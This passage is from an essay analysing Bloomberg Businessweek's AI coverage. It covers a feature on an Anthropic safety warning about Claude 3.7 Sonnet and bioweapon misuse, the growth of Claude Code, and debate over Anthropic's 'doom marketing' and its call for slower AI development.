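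The issue was broader than the list suggests. In his note, Stone also mentioned articles about Anthropic, Apple's difficulties, and AI-generated material that could make the web useless. The last is about a present harm. Another article considered whether AI could cause widespread economic damage and job losses, which is more a forecast of harm than a report of it. But apart from the Anthropic feature, no article Stone described was mainly about whether people could lose control of AI or use it to kill on a large scale. None obviously covered the most alarming possibility in his note, an AI that overthrows a government.

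The magazine took a business approach to AI before Stone became editor. The newsletter also linked to earlier issues on technology, including one from June 2023 titled "Can AI Save Silicon Valley?"

### The warning at Anthropic

The Anthropic feature is the closest link between Stone's note and the rest of the issue. Ghaffary, from the technology team's AI group, wrote the feature, which Stone described as a story about a company trying to win the AI race "without losing its soul".

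Bloomberg's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025; online title) opens with a message to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in mid-February 2025. Senior members of the safety team were worried about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company planned to release within days. They thought that without the right safeguards, people could use it to help create bioweapons. Anthropic was already hurrying to keep up with its competitors.

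This opening is more informative about risk than anything in Stone's note. It identifies a specific model and misuse, and the company's own specialists raised the alarm. Casagrande had shown officials two years earlier what an expert could get from a chatbot, and now a leading AI company was worried about the same danger in a product it was about to sell.

The feature is best classified as both business and governance. Its headline is about sales, and both the headline and Stone's description focus on whether Anthropic can compete and keep its principles. A catastrophic-risk story would need details of the tests, such as which steps towards a weapon the model could help with and whether the safeguards blocked that help.

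Readers also have reason to treat the scene with some caution. Anthropic sells itself as the ethical choice, so a story about an executive who takes a safety warning seriously helps its reputation. Only the test results could settle how dangerous the model was, not the warning or the company's interest in publicising it.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

Later in 2025, Bloomberg reported on a present harm, delusions among ChatGPT users. Its 2026 coverage of Anthropic was more about money. *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut*, published on 20 February, is about Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Boris Cherny had started it as a side project in an experimental part of the company. Engineers took to it so quickly that Amodei asked him whether he was forcing them to use it.

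This Bloomberg story is about an unexpected business success, and its headline and opening describe how popular and profitable the AI tool became. It would suit Stone's magazine well, although it is not clear that Businessweek published it. The same events could have led to a story about risk, because when an AI company's engineers rely on an AI tool, the tool helps build its successors, and mistakes that people miss could carry over into them.

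Stone's own choices are harder to trace in 2026. In the April memo that Roush published, he and Aley praised a recent cover story, Beam's article on prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* reported that Anthropic, by then worth $965 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and, days later, had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by making them sound dangerously powerful. This story has no confirmed connection to Businessweek either.

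The critics' suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic's offer would not require it to slow down unless its rivals did too. But the condition also has an honest explanation, since a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's motives also have little bearing on whether its warning is correct, because a company can profit from describing a real danger. Investors deciding whether to buy its shares and the voters in Bloomberg's headline would both need to know how likely the danger is, and they could not work that out from the company's incentives alone.
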